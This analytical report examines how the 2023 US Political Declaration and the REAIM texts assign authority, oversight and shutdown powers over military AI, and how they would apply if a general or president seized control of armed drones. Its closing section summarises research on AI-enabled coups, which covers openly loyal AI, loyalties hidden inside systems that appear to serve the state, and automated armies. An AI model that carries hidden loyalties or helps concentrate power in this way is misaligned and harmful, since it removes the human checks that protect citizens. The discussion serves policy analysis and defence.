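### The Call to Action

In point 6 of REAIM's Call to Action, supporters promise to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when militaries use AI. This commits them only to trying, so a state that tried and failed would have kept its promise. The "humans" could be anyone from a drone operator to a president. The person held accountable for a decision also need not be the person who made it. An air force could punish an operator for a strike that a general ordered and still claim that a human had been accountable.

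Point 12 of the Call to Action stresses the importance of "human oversight of the use of AI systems". In this respect it goes further than the Declaration's senior-official clause, which covers development and deployment but, on the American reading, not use. However, the overseer can have any rank, so a corporal watching a screen could provide this oversight.

The supporters also bear in mind "human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". An army could take this to mean that an operator with four seconds to check each target needs more time or fewer targets. It could also conclude that people are too slow and that software should do most of the checking. The first reading fits better, because the point is about ensuring human oversight, but the wording does not exclude the second.

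Point 11 acknowledges the "distributed nature of military decision making", which is one reason it can be hard to tell who decided what. The supporters concluded that they should pay close attention to every stage from development to use, but they did not recommend a particular decision-maker for any stage.

Opinio Juris' *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain* quotes Tobias Vestner and Juliette François-Blouin, who called the document "relatively unspecific regarding concrete measures and prudent in terms of commitment". That is a fair description of its points on authority. The article also reports that the technology chief of Saab, a Swedish arms manufacturer, asked governments at the summit for more guidance on accountability because international humanitarian law "is not precise enough". However, this was the first summit on the subject, and the document's supporters admitted in point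 3 that they could not fully anticipate the effects of military AI. They left the details to national frameworks, which point 19 invites states to develop.

### The Blueprint for Action

REAIM's Blueprint for Action states in point 9(c) that responsibility and accountability "can never be transferred to machines". A commander therefore cannot excuse an unlawful attack by blaming the software. But if drones on an autonomous patrol sink a ferry, the controller, the officer who ordered the patrol and the official who approved the drones could still blame one another, and point 9(c) does not help determine which of them is responsible.

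Point 9(d) comes closest to the Declaration's deactivation clause, Paragraph J. Both call for "appropriate safeguards" and address unintended consequences, but Paragraph J also recommends an ability to respond once a system behaves in unintended ways. The safeguards in point 9(d) only have to "reduce the risks of malfunctions or unintended consequences", which a state could do through testing and better data, without having a way to stop a system after a malfunction had begun.

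Point 9(e) of the Blueprint calls for appropriate human involvement in the development, deployment and use of military AI, including "measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force". This wording includes both "judgement", the American term, and "control", which most governments preferred. Carnegie Council, a nonprofit that works on ethics in international affairs, reports that the United States was among the states that endorsed the Blueprint. The phrase "relate to" makes the compromise easier to accept but also weaker. For example, a training course on a targeting program relates to human judgement even if the officers who take it later have no time to exercise that judgement.

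The Blueprint is more specific about which systems deserve attention. Point 4 suggests a list of "high impact applications":

- AI-enabled weapons;
- software that supports decisions in combat operations;
- AI in cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations.

The Declaration does not define its similar term, "high-consequence applications". A government that has endorsed both texts could use this list to decide which systems its senior officials should oversee. It would have to make that connection itself, because point 4 recommends only "particular policy attention".

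In point 10 of the Blueprint, the endorsers commit to further discussions on developing measures for responsible AI, and they name "robust national oversight mechanisms" as one possible measure. A state could honour this commitment by taking part in conferences, without setting up an oversight body. The Blueprint also does not specify what powers a robust mechanism would have.

Point 5 restores the sentence on human control over nuclear decisions that the American drafters had removed from the Declaration. The endorsers added that this is "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which probably made the sentence easier to accept for governments worried about legitimising these weapons. Like the original, the restored sentence does not specify which human should be in control.

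The words "command and control" occur only in the Blueprint's opening sentence, in a list of military activities that AI could transform. None of the Blueprint's 20 points recommends keeping a human chain of command.

Lee, in *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military*, described the guidelines as more practical than those of 2023. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, wrote for Carnegie Council that the principles reflect the "lowest common denominator" of agreement. That describes point 9(c) well, since few governments would claim that a machine can bear responsibility. It is less accurate for points 5 and 9(e), which cover subjects that had divided governments.

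### The Pathways to Action

In REAIM's Pathways to Action, the endorsers turned from general principles to how armed forces organise themselves. Under point 10, states and individuals should remain accountable for "both actions and omissions" throughout a system's life. If a controller sees a drone heading for a village and does nothing, point 10 supports holding the controller accountable, but it does not recommend giving the controller a means of stopping the drone. The nearest word to deactivation in the text is "decommissioning" in point 9, which means retiring a system from service.

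Point 12 says that decision support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". These systems analyse information for commanders and may recommend what to do, such as which of several buildings to attack. An officer who accepts every recommendation without reading it has let the software replace his or her judgement.

That sentence does not apply to a drone that selects and attacks targets itself, because such a drone is not a decision support system. The next, more flexible sentence applies instead. It makes the appropriate degree of human involvement depend on the context, the system's function and capabilities, the risks and benefits, and human factors such as fatigue. A state could cite these factors to justify very little human involvement in some attacks.

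Under point 13, states should train the people in the chain of command as well as those who operate the systems, including a period of familiarisation before operational use. Because the point sets no upper limit on rank, it would cover a defence minister who approves air strikes. The training would improve the minister's knowledge of the system but would not change what he or she may order.

### Does a "clear" chain limit who is at the top?

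In point 20, the endorsers encourage "clear chains of command and control to ensure individual responsibility" for operations involving AI. A chain of command is clear when the people in it know whose orders to follow and who is responsible for the result.

That standard would count against a navy letting both a regional admiral and the head of a drone unit give orders to the same swarm without settling whose orders take priority. It would also count against letting a presidential adviser with no military post phone targets in to drone crews. In either case, investigators could struggle to establish who was responsible for an attack.

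But a chain of command can be "clear" whether it is headed by a president, a committee of generals or a colonel who has seized power. Such a chain might even be clearer than one in which a cabinet, a defence minister and a joint staff all have a say. Point 20 makes it easier to find the responsible person after an attack, but it does not recommend that anyone be able to restrain that person beforehand.

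The Declaration's introduction calls the chain of command "human", but point 20 does not. This probably matters little, because point 20 aims at individual responsibility and point 10 assigns responsibility to people and states, not machines.

Point 20 is also broader than the Declaration's phrase because it calls for individual responsibility for "relevant functions across the life cycles", which would include testing and procurement. If an official decides that one controller can monitor forty drones, the state should be able to identify that official, even if he or she is outside the operational chain. This would partly address Moyes's concern about responsibility being spread too widely.

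### The authority of a focal point

Point 21 encourages states to designate a "national focal point", such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer or equivalent", to "facilitate" coordination across government, responsible practices and international cooperation. It does not give the focal point authority to approve a system, withdraw it from service or give orders to a military unit.

Suppose such an officer learns that a targeting program performed badly in night-time tests. She can circulate the results, bring the army and the procurement office together, and ask engineers in another ministry for help. If the army still wants to field the program, she can only warn whoever makes the decision. She may have a lot of influence, but that would depend on whether the minister trusts her.

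A state may give the post more power, for instance by requiring the officer's signature before fielding. If the officer were senior enough and supervised high-consequence projects, the state could also count that supervision towards Paragraph C of the Declaration. Merely appointing a coordinator would not be enough, because a coordinator might never supervise a project. The title "Chief" suggests a high rank, but it is only an example, and a state could choose a mid-level official.

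Other governments may find it hard to learn what powers a focal point has. Under point 23, states are to share information on their "governance structures and oversight arrangements", but only voluntarily and where this is consistent with national security.

### Verbs and addressees

The Declaration's measures address states, while the REAIM texts also address companies, researchers and civil society. In the Call to Action, "we" means anyone who supports it, so a software company that supports it also promises to work for human responsibility. The company might design a program that records which officer accepted each recommendation, but neither a company nor a university can decide which officer should have the authority to accept them.

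The verbs in the Call to Action suit this mixed audience. Seven of its 25 points open with "We recognise", which expresses a belief without asking anyone to act. "Affirm" is a little stronger, because the supporters vouch for a principle. When they "invite" or "encourage" others to act, the others are free to decline.

The endorsers rarely use the word "commit", and they use it mainly for talks. Supporters of the Call to Action are "committed to continuing the global dialogue". The Blueprint's three commitments are to discussions, cooperation on capacity-building and more dialogue. The word does not appear in the Pathways text.

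All the recommendations in the Pathways text are invitations to "all stakeholders, as applicable". The endorsers invite them to "ensure" accountability, "conduct" legal reviews and "maintain" audit trails, but use the weaker verb "encourage" for chains of command and focal points.

Governments seem to have been more willing to accept strong wording on reviews and records than on the structure of their own command, though the text gives no reason for the difference. Another possible explanation is that companies and universities have no military chain of command, so they can only offer encouragement. This seems less likely because legal reviews of weapons are also mainly a task for states, and there the endorsers chose the firmer "conduct".

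Soft wording can help keep governments involved. Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN's disarmament research institute called the Blueprint "an incremental step forward", according to Carnegie Council, and warned that going "too fast, too soon" could put many countries off. The hosts also made modest claims for it. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called it a "declarative document", and according to the summit's closing speech, what countries built with it would depend on "the level of our commitment".

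### What the Global Commission recommends

The Dutch foreign ministry launched the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM) at the 2023 summit to advise governments, militaries and industry. Its chair is Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister. The 17 other commissioners include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Michael Horowitz, who explained the American senior reviews to reporters when he worked at the Pentagon. *Responsible by Design* (2025) sets out the commission's advice. It represents the commissioners' own views, and the states that endorsed the Pathways text only "take note" of it.

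GC REAIM recommends that states formally map the roles and responsibilities of everyone involved in a system, from its design to its retirement. It also recommends audit trails that record the points where humans intervened. Both measures are more concrete versions of what point 20 of the Pathways text encourages, and they would make it harder for officials to blame one another after an accident. Each government would still decide who had which role.

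The commission's main concern about senior leaders is that they understand the technology. It adopts a nine-stage life cycle from the standards association of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. One stage includes making sure that political leaders and top commanders understand a system, including how it might fail. At the next stage, operational commanders settle how they will decide on its use. The description of these stages does not give political leaders a veto.

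One of the commission's guiding principles is that engineers should build AI so that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators". This probably means that people, not machines, must be responsible for critical decisions. Taken literally, it would put the heaviest burden on the person at the console, who may have had only a few seconds to check a recommendation. But elsewhere the commissioners describe responsibility as shared among individuals and groups, warn against leaving flaws for users who can do little about them, and recommend "clear command responsibility" in both planning and carrying out operations.

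The commission also warns against applying the doctrine of command responsibility to the relationship between a commander and a machine.

On oversight, GC REAIM fears that fast and complex systems could turn people into "rubber stampers". It does not recommend constant supervision of every system, since some older weapons also operate with little or none, and the need for it depends on the task. Instead, it describes several ways to make human oversight more effective:

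- The system gives operators signals or evidence that its output may be wrong, so that they can question or override it.
- Designers set moral and legal limits in advance, and the system cannot act outside them.
- The system flags a difficult choice in which no option is clearly better, and a human decides.

These techniques could help an operator who has the authority to overrule the software. If the operator has orders to follow its recommendations, better warnings will not change who decides.

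The commission goes further than the REAIM texts on stopping a system. It calls for "mandatory risk classification and termination obligations", although that recommendation does not specify who would have to terminate a system, or when. It also recommends procedures for systems to alert operators to unexpected situations that could threaten the lives of civilians or other protected people. If a system produces unexpected results, the commission says, the military should investigate how its personnel were using the system and reconsider whether to deploy it.

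Operators should also have secure channels "within the military chain of command" to report misuse or malfunctions. Such reports could reach a commander with the authority to stop the system. The channels work less well if that commander is misusing the system, because the report might go straight to him or her. Reporting to an inspector outside the chain would be safer for the operator.

The commission's most ambitious recommendation is that states agree "at a legally binding level" that the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons should remain under human control. The commission weakens this by accepting "national policy declarations" as an alternative to an international agreement, since a government can usually abandon its own policy more easily than a treaty. The recommendation is also narrower than point 5 of the Blueprint, which also covers the analysts whose warnings inform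 the decision and the crews who carry it out.

The commission had hoped the third summit would produce a "Plan for Action". The Pathways text includes several measures the commission had recommended, such as audit trails, incident reporting and reviews after operations. It omits the termination obligations and the secure channels for operators, and it does not mention nuclear weapons.

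## What a state commits itself to by endorsing

The REAIM texts use the word "commit" mainly for further talks. States that endorse the 2023 Declaration say they "will" implement its measures, which makes it the firmest promise of the four texts. The promise is still political, and no court or inspector enforces it. The meetings that were supposed to give it more substance seem to have ended after a single plenary.

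### From "must" to "will"

The wording of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* has four levels of strength.

| Wording | What it applies to | What endorsing adds |
|---|---|---|
| "must" | Compliance with international law | Nothing, because the law already binds the state |
| "needs to" | Accountability, including a human chain of command | Agreement with a principle |
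| "should" | The ten measures, A to J | A stated belief about what states ought to do |
| "will" | The six undertakings | A stated intention to act |

A state that endorses the Declaration announces that its own senior officials will oversee its high-consequence projects. This commitment comes from the first undertaking, under which the endorsing states "will" implement the ten measures "when developing, deploying, or using military AI capabilities". The sentence that introduces the measures expresses only what those states "believe", and would not by itself commit a government to arranging senior oversight.

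This undertaking does not make the measures stricter. A state that promises to implement Paragraph C promises oversight, not a veto. A state without any military AI has nothing to implement yet, so endorsing requires little of it. That may help explain the variety of the early endorsers. DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration* quotes Horowitz as saying in January 2024 that they were "not just the usual suspects".

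Under the second undertaking, states will make their commitment public and "release appropriate information regarding their implementation". Such information could show outsiders which officials hold which powers, but the Declaration sets no deadline or format and names no body to receive it. Britain's published directive on military AI could count, and perhaps so could a paragraph on a ministry's website. The United States published the rules for its senior reviews but said little about the reviews themselves.

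The other undertakings are also loose:

- States will support "other appropriate efforts" towards responsible and lawful use. A government that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons can include the treaty talks among these efforts, and a government that opposes one can leave them out.
- They will continue discussions among themselves.
- They will promote the measures' implementation, and refine them or add new ones. They could use this undertaking to define "high-consequence", or to recommend that a named official be able to stop a deployed system. The Declaration does not specify whether every endorser would have to agree to such a change.
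- They will promote the measures to the rest of the world, "without prejudice to ongoing discussions on related subjects in other fora".

### Could a public promise become law?

It would be very hard to argue that states concluded a treaty by endorsing the Declaration. Governments make a treaty when they intend to create rights and duties under international law. The two-page Declaration contains no explicit denial of that intention, but it has no provision for ratification or entry into force, and the State Department calls the measures "non-legally binding guidelines" in its summary.

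A state can sometimes bind itself without a treaty, as the International Court of Justice decided in the Nuclear Tests cases of 1974. Australia and New Zealand had sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and his ministers announced publicly that the 1974 tests would be France's last atmospheric tests. The Court held that these statements bound France, although no other state had accepted them or given anything in return. Since France now had a legal duty to stop, the Court saw nothing left to decide.

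The crucial test was whether France intended to be bound. The Court inferred that intention from the words and circumstances of the statements, and added that judges should read a statement narrowly when it limits a state's freedom of action. In 2006 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded that such a statement creates obligations only if its terms are clear and specific.

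An endorsement of the Declaration meets part of this test. It is public, it comes from a government that can speak for the state, and the word "will" sounds like a promise. It probably fails on intention, because the government that wrote the text and collected the endorsements described it as non-binding from the start. It is also weak on clarity, because a judge would struggle to decide whether a deputy minister had "effectively and appropriately" overseen a software project. France's promise was clearer because it was to stop an activity that other countries could detect.

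A later case makes it even less likely that the Declaration is binding. In 1986, in a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali, a chamber of the same court refused to treat a public statement by Mali's president as a legal commitment. One of its reasons was that the two countries could have made a formal agreement instead. The governments that endorsed the Declaration could also have negotiated a treaty.

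A single government could still bind itself by going further. If a president told the UN General Assembly that her country accepted a legal duty never to use an autonomous weapon without the defence minister's approval, her statement might well meet the 1974 test. The duty would then come from her speech, not from her country's endorsement of the Declaration.

The measures could also become customary law, which forms when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. If most armed forces had senior officials oversee their AI for many years, lawyers might begin to argue that customary law required such oversight. The endorsements would be weak evidence for that argument, since states gave them on the understanding that the text was voluntary.

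### What other governments can do about a broken promise

Suppose an endorsing state fields software that picks targets for its artillery, and no senior official has overseen the project. If an allied government finds out, the Declaration gives it no right to inspect the software, no committee to complain to and no procedure for suspending the offender. Paragraph F recommends that a state's defence personnel be able to audit how its systems were developed, but Steene and Jenks note that this does not extend to anyone outside that state's defence establishment.

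The ally could protest in private or in public, or refuse to connect its own systems to the software. A member of parliament could ask the defence minister to name the senior official who supervised the project. These pressures can work, especially if the minister has boasted of the endorsement. They depend on somebody finding out, which is why the loose commitment to publish information matters so much.

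The Declaration has no withdrawal procedure, whereas a state leaving the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons must give a year's notice. A state can abandon the Declaration with a press release or stop acting on it without any announcement, so it is hard to tell from a government's silence whether it still follows the Declaration.

### One plenary, then a halt

The endorsing states formed their working groups at their first plenary, in March 2024, which had 161 participants, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Breaking Defense reported that the three groups had about a year to develop their ideas before a second plenary in 2025.

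The two clauses most relevant to authority went to different groups. Austria's group on oversight took the role of senior officials, and the group led by the United States and Bahrain took the safeguards, including deactivation. Separating policy from engineering was reasonable, but the question of which official may order a shutdown involves both, and each group could easily have left it to the other.

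The agenda drew heavily on American practice, including an online toolkit that the Pentagon had published for its own staff. Mortelmans told Breaking Defense that the Declaration should not be "just a piece of paper". Mallory Stewart, then the assistant secretary of state for arms control, saw an advantage in governments discussing their difficulties in private. Privacy probably did make officials more candid, but outsiders cannot tell whether Austria's group ever agreed on what "oversee" requires.

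In November 2023 the State Department promised to work with the other endorsers to "build on this important development", in a statement quoted by Joint Base San Antonio, an American military base. The process stopped with the change of US administration in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, and the second plenary does not appear to have taken place. Austria still called itself a co-chair of its group in 2025, so some of the structure may have remained after the meetings stopped.

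The United States does not seem to have formally withdrawn its endorsement, but its policy has moved far from the Declaration. Just Security reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". The strategy sets the limit on AI at "any lawful use". The Declaration's measures on oversight, training and safeguards go beyond what the law requires, so this policy leaves little reason to follow them unless another American rule requires them.

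The halt is also hard to reconcile with the fourth undertaking, in which the endorsing states promised to continue discussions. American officials could reply that the text does not specify how often to meet, or that diplomats can talk without a plenary. The other endorsers are free to meet without the United States. Just Security, like Horowitz and Kahn, suggested that the REAIM summits could take over the practical work.

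### Who stands behind each text

| Text | Endorsing states | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Declaration | 32 at the launch in November 2023, 54 by March 2024 | China, Russia |
| Call to Action, 2023 | 57 at launch | Russia, Brazil, India, Israel, South Africa |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | 61 at launch | China |
| Pathways to Action, 2026 | 35 at the summit, 45 by July 2026 | United States, China, Russia |

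The figure of 54 states endorsing the Declaration comes from Akin Gump, an American law firm. It is now old, and other states may have joined since. Endorsement is also weak evidence of a government's present views, as the American example shows.

China's position has varied between texts. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* reports that China supported the Call to Action, as did every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the organisers had not invited. China then refused to endorse the Blueprint, mainly because of its wording on human involvement in nuclear decisions, according to Just Security. Yet two months later Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may have objected to the Blueprint's wider wording, which also covers the actions that inform and execute that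 decision. A Reuters report in Dawn omits China from the endorsers at both early summits, which is correct only for the second.

The Pathways text attracted less support than its predecessors. Only 35 of the 85 states at A Coruña endorsed it during the summit. Yasmin Afina of the UN's disarmament research institute, who advised the organisers, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Horowitz and Kahn instead emphasise great-power politics, arguing that governments unsure of their future relations with Washington, and to a lesser extent Beijing, hesitate to sign principles that either might oppose.

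Both explanations are plausible, and some governments may have needed more time, since ten more had joined by July. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) includes three nuclear-armed states, France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, but not Poland or the three Baltic states, which are among the NATO members most exposed to Russia. These four may be reluctant to accept limits that Russia rejects, although Finland, which has a long border with Russia, is on the list.

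### Do voluntary texts get in the way of a treaty?

Stop Killer Robots, the campaign that called the draft Declaration backward, also accused the United States of "an attempt to radically undermine global effort" towards a treaty on autonomous weapons. A voluntary text could weaken that effort in several ways. A government under pressure to support a ban could cite its endorsement as proof that it had already acted. Small foreign ministries have few arms control specialists, and each new summit takes time they could spend on treaty talks. Loose phrases such as "appropriate care" could also become the starting point for treaty negotiations and displace stricter ones.

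The UN secretary-general recorded a milder version of this worry in a 2025 report on military AI. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), he listed the Declaration and the REAIM summits among useful initiatives, but also noted the view that efforts outside the United Nations risk fragmentation and could undermine more inclusive work.

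Little evidence suggests that the voluntary texts have held the treaty back so far. The consensus rule had let opponents block progress for years before the Declaration existed. In November 2026 seven states proposed negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, and four of them, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama, had endorsed the Pathways text. Austria had also led one of the Declaration's working groups. Endorsing a voluntary text did not stop these governments from seeking a binding one, though it may have given less enthusiastic governments an excuse not to.

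The case for voluntary texts is mainly about speed. Horowitz and Kahn complain that the UN talks on autonomous weapons continue "at the glacial pace of international bureaucracy" while armed forces are already adopting AI under "a patchwork of haphazard policies". They think militaries mostly want to learn how to use AI safely and effectively, and that voluntary forums help them share good practice. Horowitz has a stake in this argument because he promoted the Declaration while working at the Pentagon. But the Declaration gained 22 endorsers in less than five months, while governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on an instrument.

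Those endorsements show how quickly governments signed, but they don't show whether governments changed who supervises their weapons. American officials had hoped to describe irresponsible behaviour "in far more granular detail" than the first REAIM text, according to Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026). They partly succeeded, in that the Declaration mentions senior officials and deactivation. Making those clauses precise then depended heavily on the United States, and the work stopped when it lost interest. A treaty with regular conferences could have continued without American participation, although it would not have bound the United States either.

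A treaty on autonomous weapons would also be narrower than the Declaration and the REAIM texts. It would probably not apply to software that recommends targets to a human officer, which those texts cover. A government worried about both autonomous weapons and such software has good reason to support both a treaty and the voluntary texts.

### The General Assembly votes

The UN General Assembly has addressed the same subjects in resolutions, which are also non-binding recommendations. On 1 December 2025 it adopted three that concern human responsibility for military AI, according to Bruun and colleagues and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

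| Subject | In favour | Against | Abstaining | What the Assembly did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Underlined the role of humans in the use of force |
| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | Arranged informal talks in Geneva |
| AI in nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | 44 | Demanded "human control and oversight" of these systems |

The United States, Israel, Russia, North Korea and Burundi voted against all three resolutions. The United States had supported the earlier resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI. According to Just Security, it now warned that the resolution on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology and American forces.

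France and Britain joined the United States in voting against the nuclear resolution, although all three had promised in 2022 to keep nuclear decisions under human control. They may have objected to the demand's scope, which covers entire command and communications systems, or to the Assembly making demands about their arsenals. Like the earlier nuclear texts, the resolution does not specify which human is in control.

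The United States did not attend the informal talks on military AI held from 15 to 17 June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported that in October the United Nations was preparing a further initiative on military AI. The same month, 163 states voted for a new resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

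### The November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons

That support did not extend to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Nearly 100 countries pushed to adopt binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia were opposed, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Because the convention requires consensus, their opposition was enough to prevent its 128 parties from agreeing on such rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

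The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the group of governmental experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument remained possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Both reactions are fair, because the experts may now draft rules, but the states that oppose binding rules can still prevent them in 2028.

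Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the experts had already reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but had not settled whether it would be binding. In 2025 their draft used both disputed terms in the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment".

Bruun and colleagues report that most states accepted the phrase but disagreed about its legal weight. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross argued that international humanitarian law already requires such control and judgment. The United States considered them useful guidance, not a legal requirement. India and Israel asked whether the phrase would require control and judgment at every stage, from design to use.

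If a binding protocol included the phrase, its parties would have a legal duty that no endorser of the Declaration has accepted. The phrase would still not specify who must exercise the control. Depending on the context, a drone operator, the commander who ordered the mission or a defence minister could fulfil the duty, and the phrase gives senior officials no particular role.

Supporters of a treaty may now turn to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Just Security predicted before the conference that calls for this would be loud if the experts did not receive a full mandate to negotiate. States could also negotiate outside the United Nations, as they did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and Israel could not veto a treaty negotiated either way, but it would bind only the states that joined.

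## How the clauses apply when a leader takes personal control

The four declarations mainly address military AI that fails or that people use carelessly. They offer much less protection when the AI works well and the danger comes from the person commanding it.

Suppose a state has endorsed all four texts and keeps 200 armed drones at bases around its capital. Army headquarters gives the drones their missions, a job called tasking, and its duty officers can ground the fleet at any time. Four things might then go wrong:

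- The drones malfunction.
- A general with no legal right to command the drones sends them on a mission, and they obey.
- The president moves tasking and shutdown rights into his own office.
- The president keeps the existing procedures but gives every oversight post to a loyal follower.

Only the malfunction falls squarely under the Declaration's measures.

### A malfunctioning fleet

If a state's drones start to track ambulances as if they were army trucks after a software update, this is "unintended behavior" under Paragraph J of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The state should therefore have appropriate safeguards, which may include a way to switch the drones off. Paragraph I recommends testing and monitoring that might have caught the fault, and under Paragraph C senior officials should have overseen the drones' development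 and fielding. REAIM's Pathways to Action also recommends assessing the risk of "unanticipated, emergent behaviours" before deployment and reporting incidents afterwards.

All of this advice assumes that the people in charge want to correct the fault.

### A general without authority

The general logs in to the tasking system with a valid password and sends the drones to surround parliament, although the constitution reserves such decisions for the cabinet. Paragraph J does not clearly apply, because the drones are doing what their commander intends. The government could reply that the designers meant the drones to obey only lawful commanders. That argument would be persuasive if the engineers had built in a check on domestic missions and the general had evaded it, but not if any general's password was enough to authorize the mission.

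Paragraph H recommends "explicit, well-defined uses" for military AI. If a state's drones are officially for defending the border, using them to surround parliament falls outside that purpose. But it recommends only that engineers make a system fulfil its intended functions, not that they make other uses impossible. The state also defines the uses, and a definition such as "national security missions" would exclude very little.

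The introduction's phrase "responsible human chain of command and control" is more useful, because a responsible command answers to the state, and a general who attacks parliament with drones no longer does. Other governments could quote the phrase when they condemn him. But if the coup succeeds, he may appoint himself commander-in-chief, and the chain of command beneath him may look much the same as before.

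REAIM's Blueprint for Action covers a mutinous general more directly than the Declaration does. Point 9(b) calls for the use of military AI to comply with "applicable national and international law", and the general has broken national law. The Declaration refers only to international law, which mostly leaves each country to decide who commands its forces. Point 6 of the Blueprint also stresses security measures to stop "irresponsible actors" from acquiring and misusing military AI. That phrase was probably written with terrorists in mind, but it also describes the general.

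If a manufacturer had secretly given the general a second set of controls, an audit under Paragraph F of the Declaration might expose them before he could use them. But the paragraph covers design methods, data and documentation, and does not recommend keeping a record of who gives the drones orders and what those orders are.

### Tasking from the president's office

The president has a stronger legal justification than the general, because he is already the lawful commander-in-chief. He signs a decree under which five aides in his office assign the drones their missions. The duty officers at headquarters can no longer ground the drones.

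The chain of command is still human, and the president can argue that it is responsible because the aides answer to him and he answers to the voters. The chain is also clear, as the Pathways text recommends. The state can still deactivate the drones, so critics of the decree can make little use of Paragraph J. Paragraph C covers development and deployment, but the drones are already in service and the decree changes who orders their use. Critics could argue that the new control software is itself a high-consequence system that senior officials should oversee, but the president could assign that oversight to one of his aides.

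Paragraph G does apply directly, because the aides now use the drones and the state should train them.

National law may not prevent a leader from taking personal control. If the constitution lets the president organise command by decree, doing so complies with point 9(b) of the Blueprint. If it does not, a friendly parliament may change the law to allow it.

### Use against the country's own people

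International law matters more if the president sends the drones to break up a demonstration. The Declaration requires compliance with all applicable international law but names only international humanitarian law, which does not govern a protest or riot unless the violence amounts to an armed conflict. Point 7 of the Blueprint and point 8 of the Pathways text also name international human rights law, which does apply to a demonstration.

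The difference is partly one of emphasis, because a state must follow any human rights treaty it has joined, whether or not the Declaration mentions it. But a military lawyer who uses the Declaration as a checklist could easily review the drones only for use in war. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on the subject, governments may restrict assemblies in an emergency but may never suspend the right to life. An order to fire on peaceful demonstrators would violate that right whether it came from army headquarters or the president's aides.

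Human rights law therefore limits what the president may do with the drones, but not how many of them he may personally command. He might also transfer them to the police and then argue that the four declarations no longer cover them, because all four concern military AI.

A treaty on autonomous weapons might leave the same gap. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons does not cover riots and other internal disturbances, so a new protocol with the same scope would not cover them either. The International Committee of the Red Cross raised this problem in a statement to UN consultations, *Preserving human control over the use of force*, when it asked about the risks of using autonomous weapons for law enforcement. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint release with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, also warned of weaker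 accountability for violations of human rights law and humanitarian law.

### Loyal overseers

Suppose the president leaves tasking with the army but makes his brother defence minister and fills the other senior posts with old friends. Paragraph C does not require senior officials to be independent, so the best argument against these appointments rests on the word "effectively". A minister who ignores bad test results because the president wants the drones quickly is not overseeing them effectively.

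The minister may be both loyal and competent. He could read every test report, delay the drones until they work properly, and make sure they will obey the president in a dispute with parliament, and he would still have overseen their development effectively. Most leaders appoint people they trust, and outsiders cannot tell from the appointments alone whether an official would ever object.

The American senior reviews are open to the same problem. Three officials must approve certain autonomous weapons, but the President nominates all three and can dismiss them. The Senate must confirm them, which gives the legislature some say over who can veto a weapon. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, reports that some lawmakers see recent dismissals of top military leaders as politically motivated. This does not show that the dismissals affected any weapons review, but requiring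 three approvals offers less protection if all the officials fear for their jobs.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Paragraph J addresses the danger that a machine will depart from what humans intend. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, that an obedient machine can be dangerous too.

Anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers must occupy buildings, officials must carry out decrees and technicians must keep communications running, and any of them may refuse, delay or warn others. If AI can do their work, a leader needs fewer of them. The report describes three ways this could happen. Heads of government or companies could build AI systems that are openly loyal to them, someone could hide a loyalty in systems that seem to serve the state, or a small group could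 gain exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at tasks like planning and hacking.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a dictator could build an automated army and police force "designed to follow orders with total loyalty". Insiders, foreign hackers or employees of the companies that build such a force could also take control of it, as could someone already in office, in a "self-coup".

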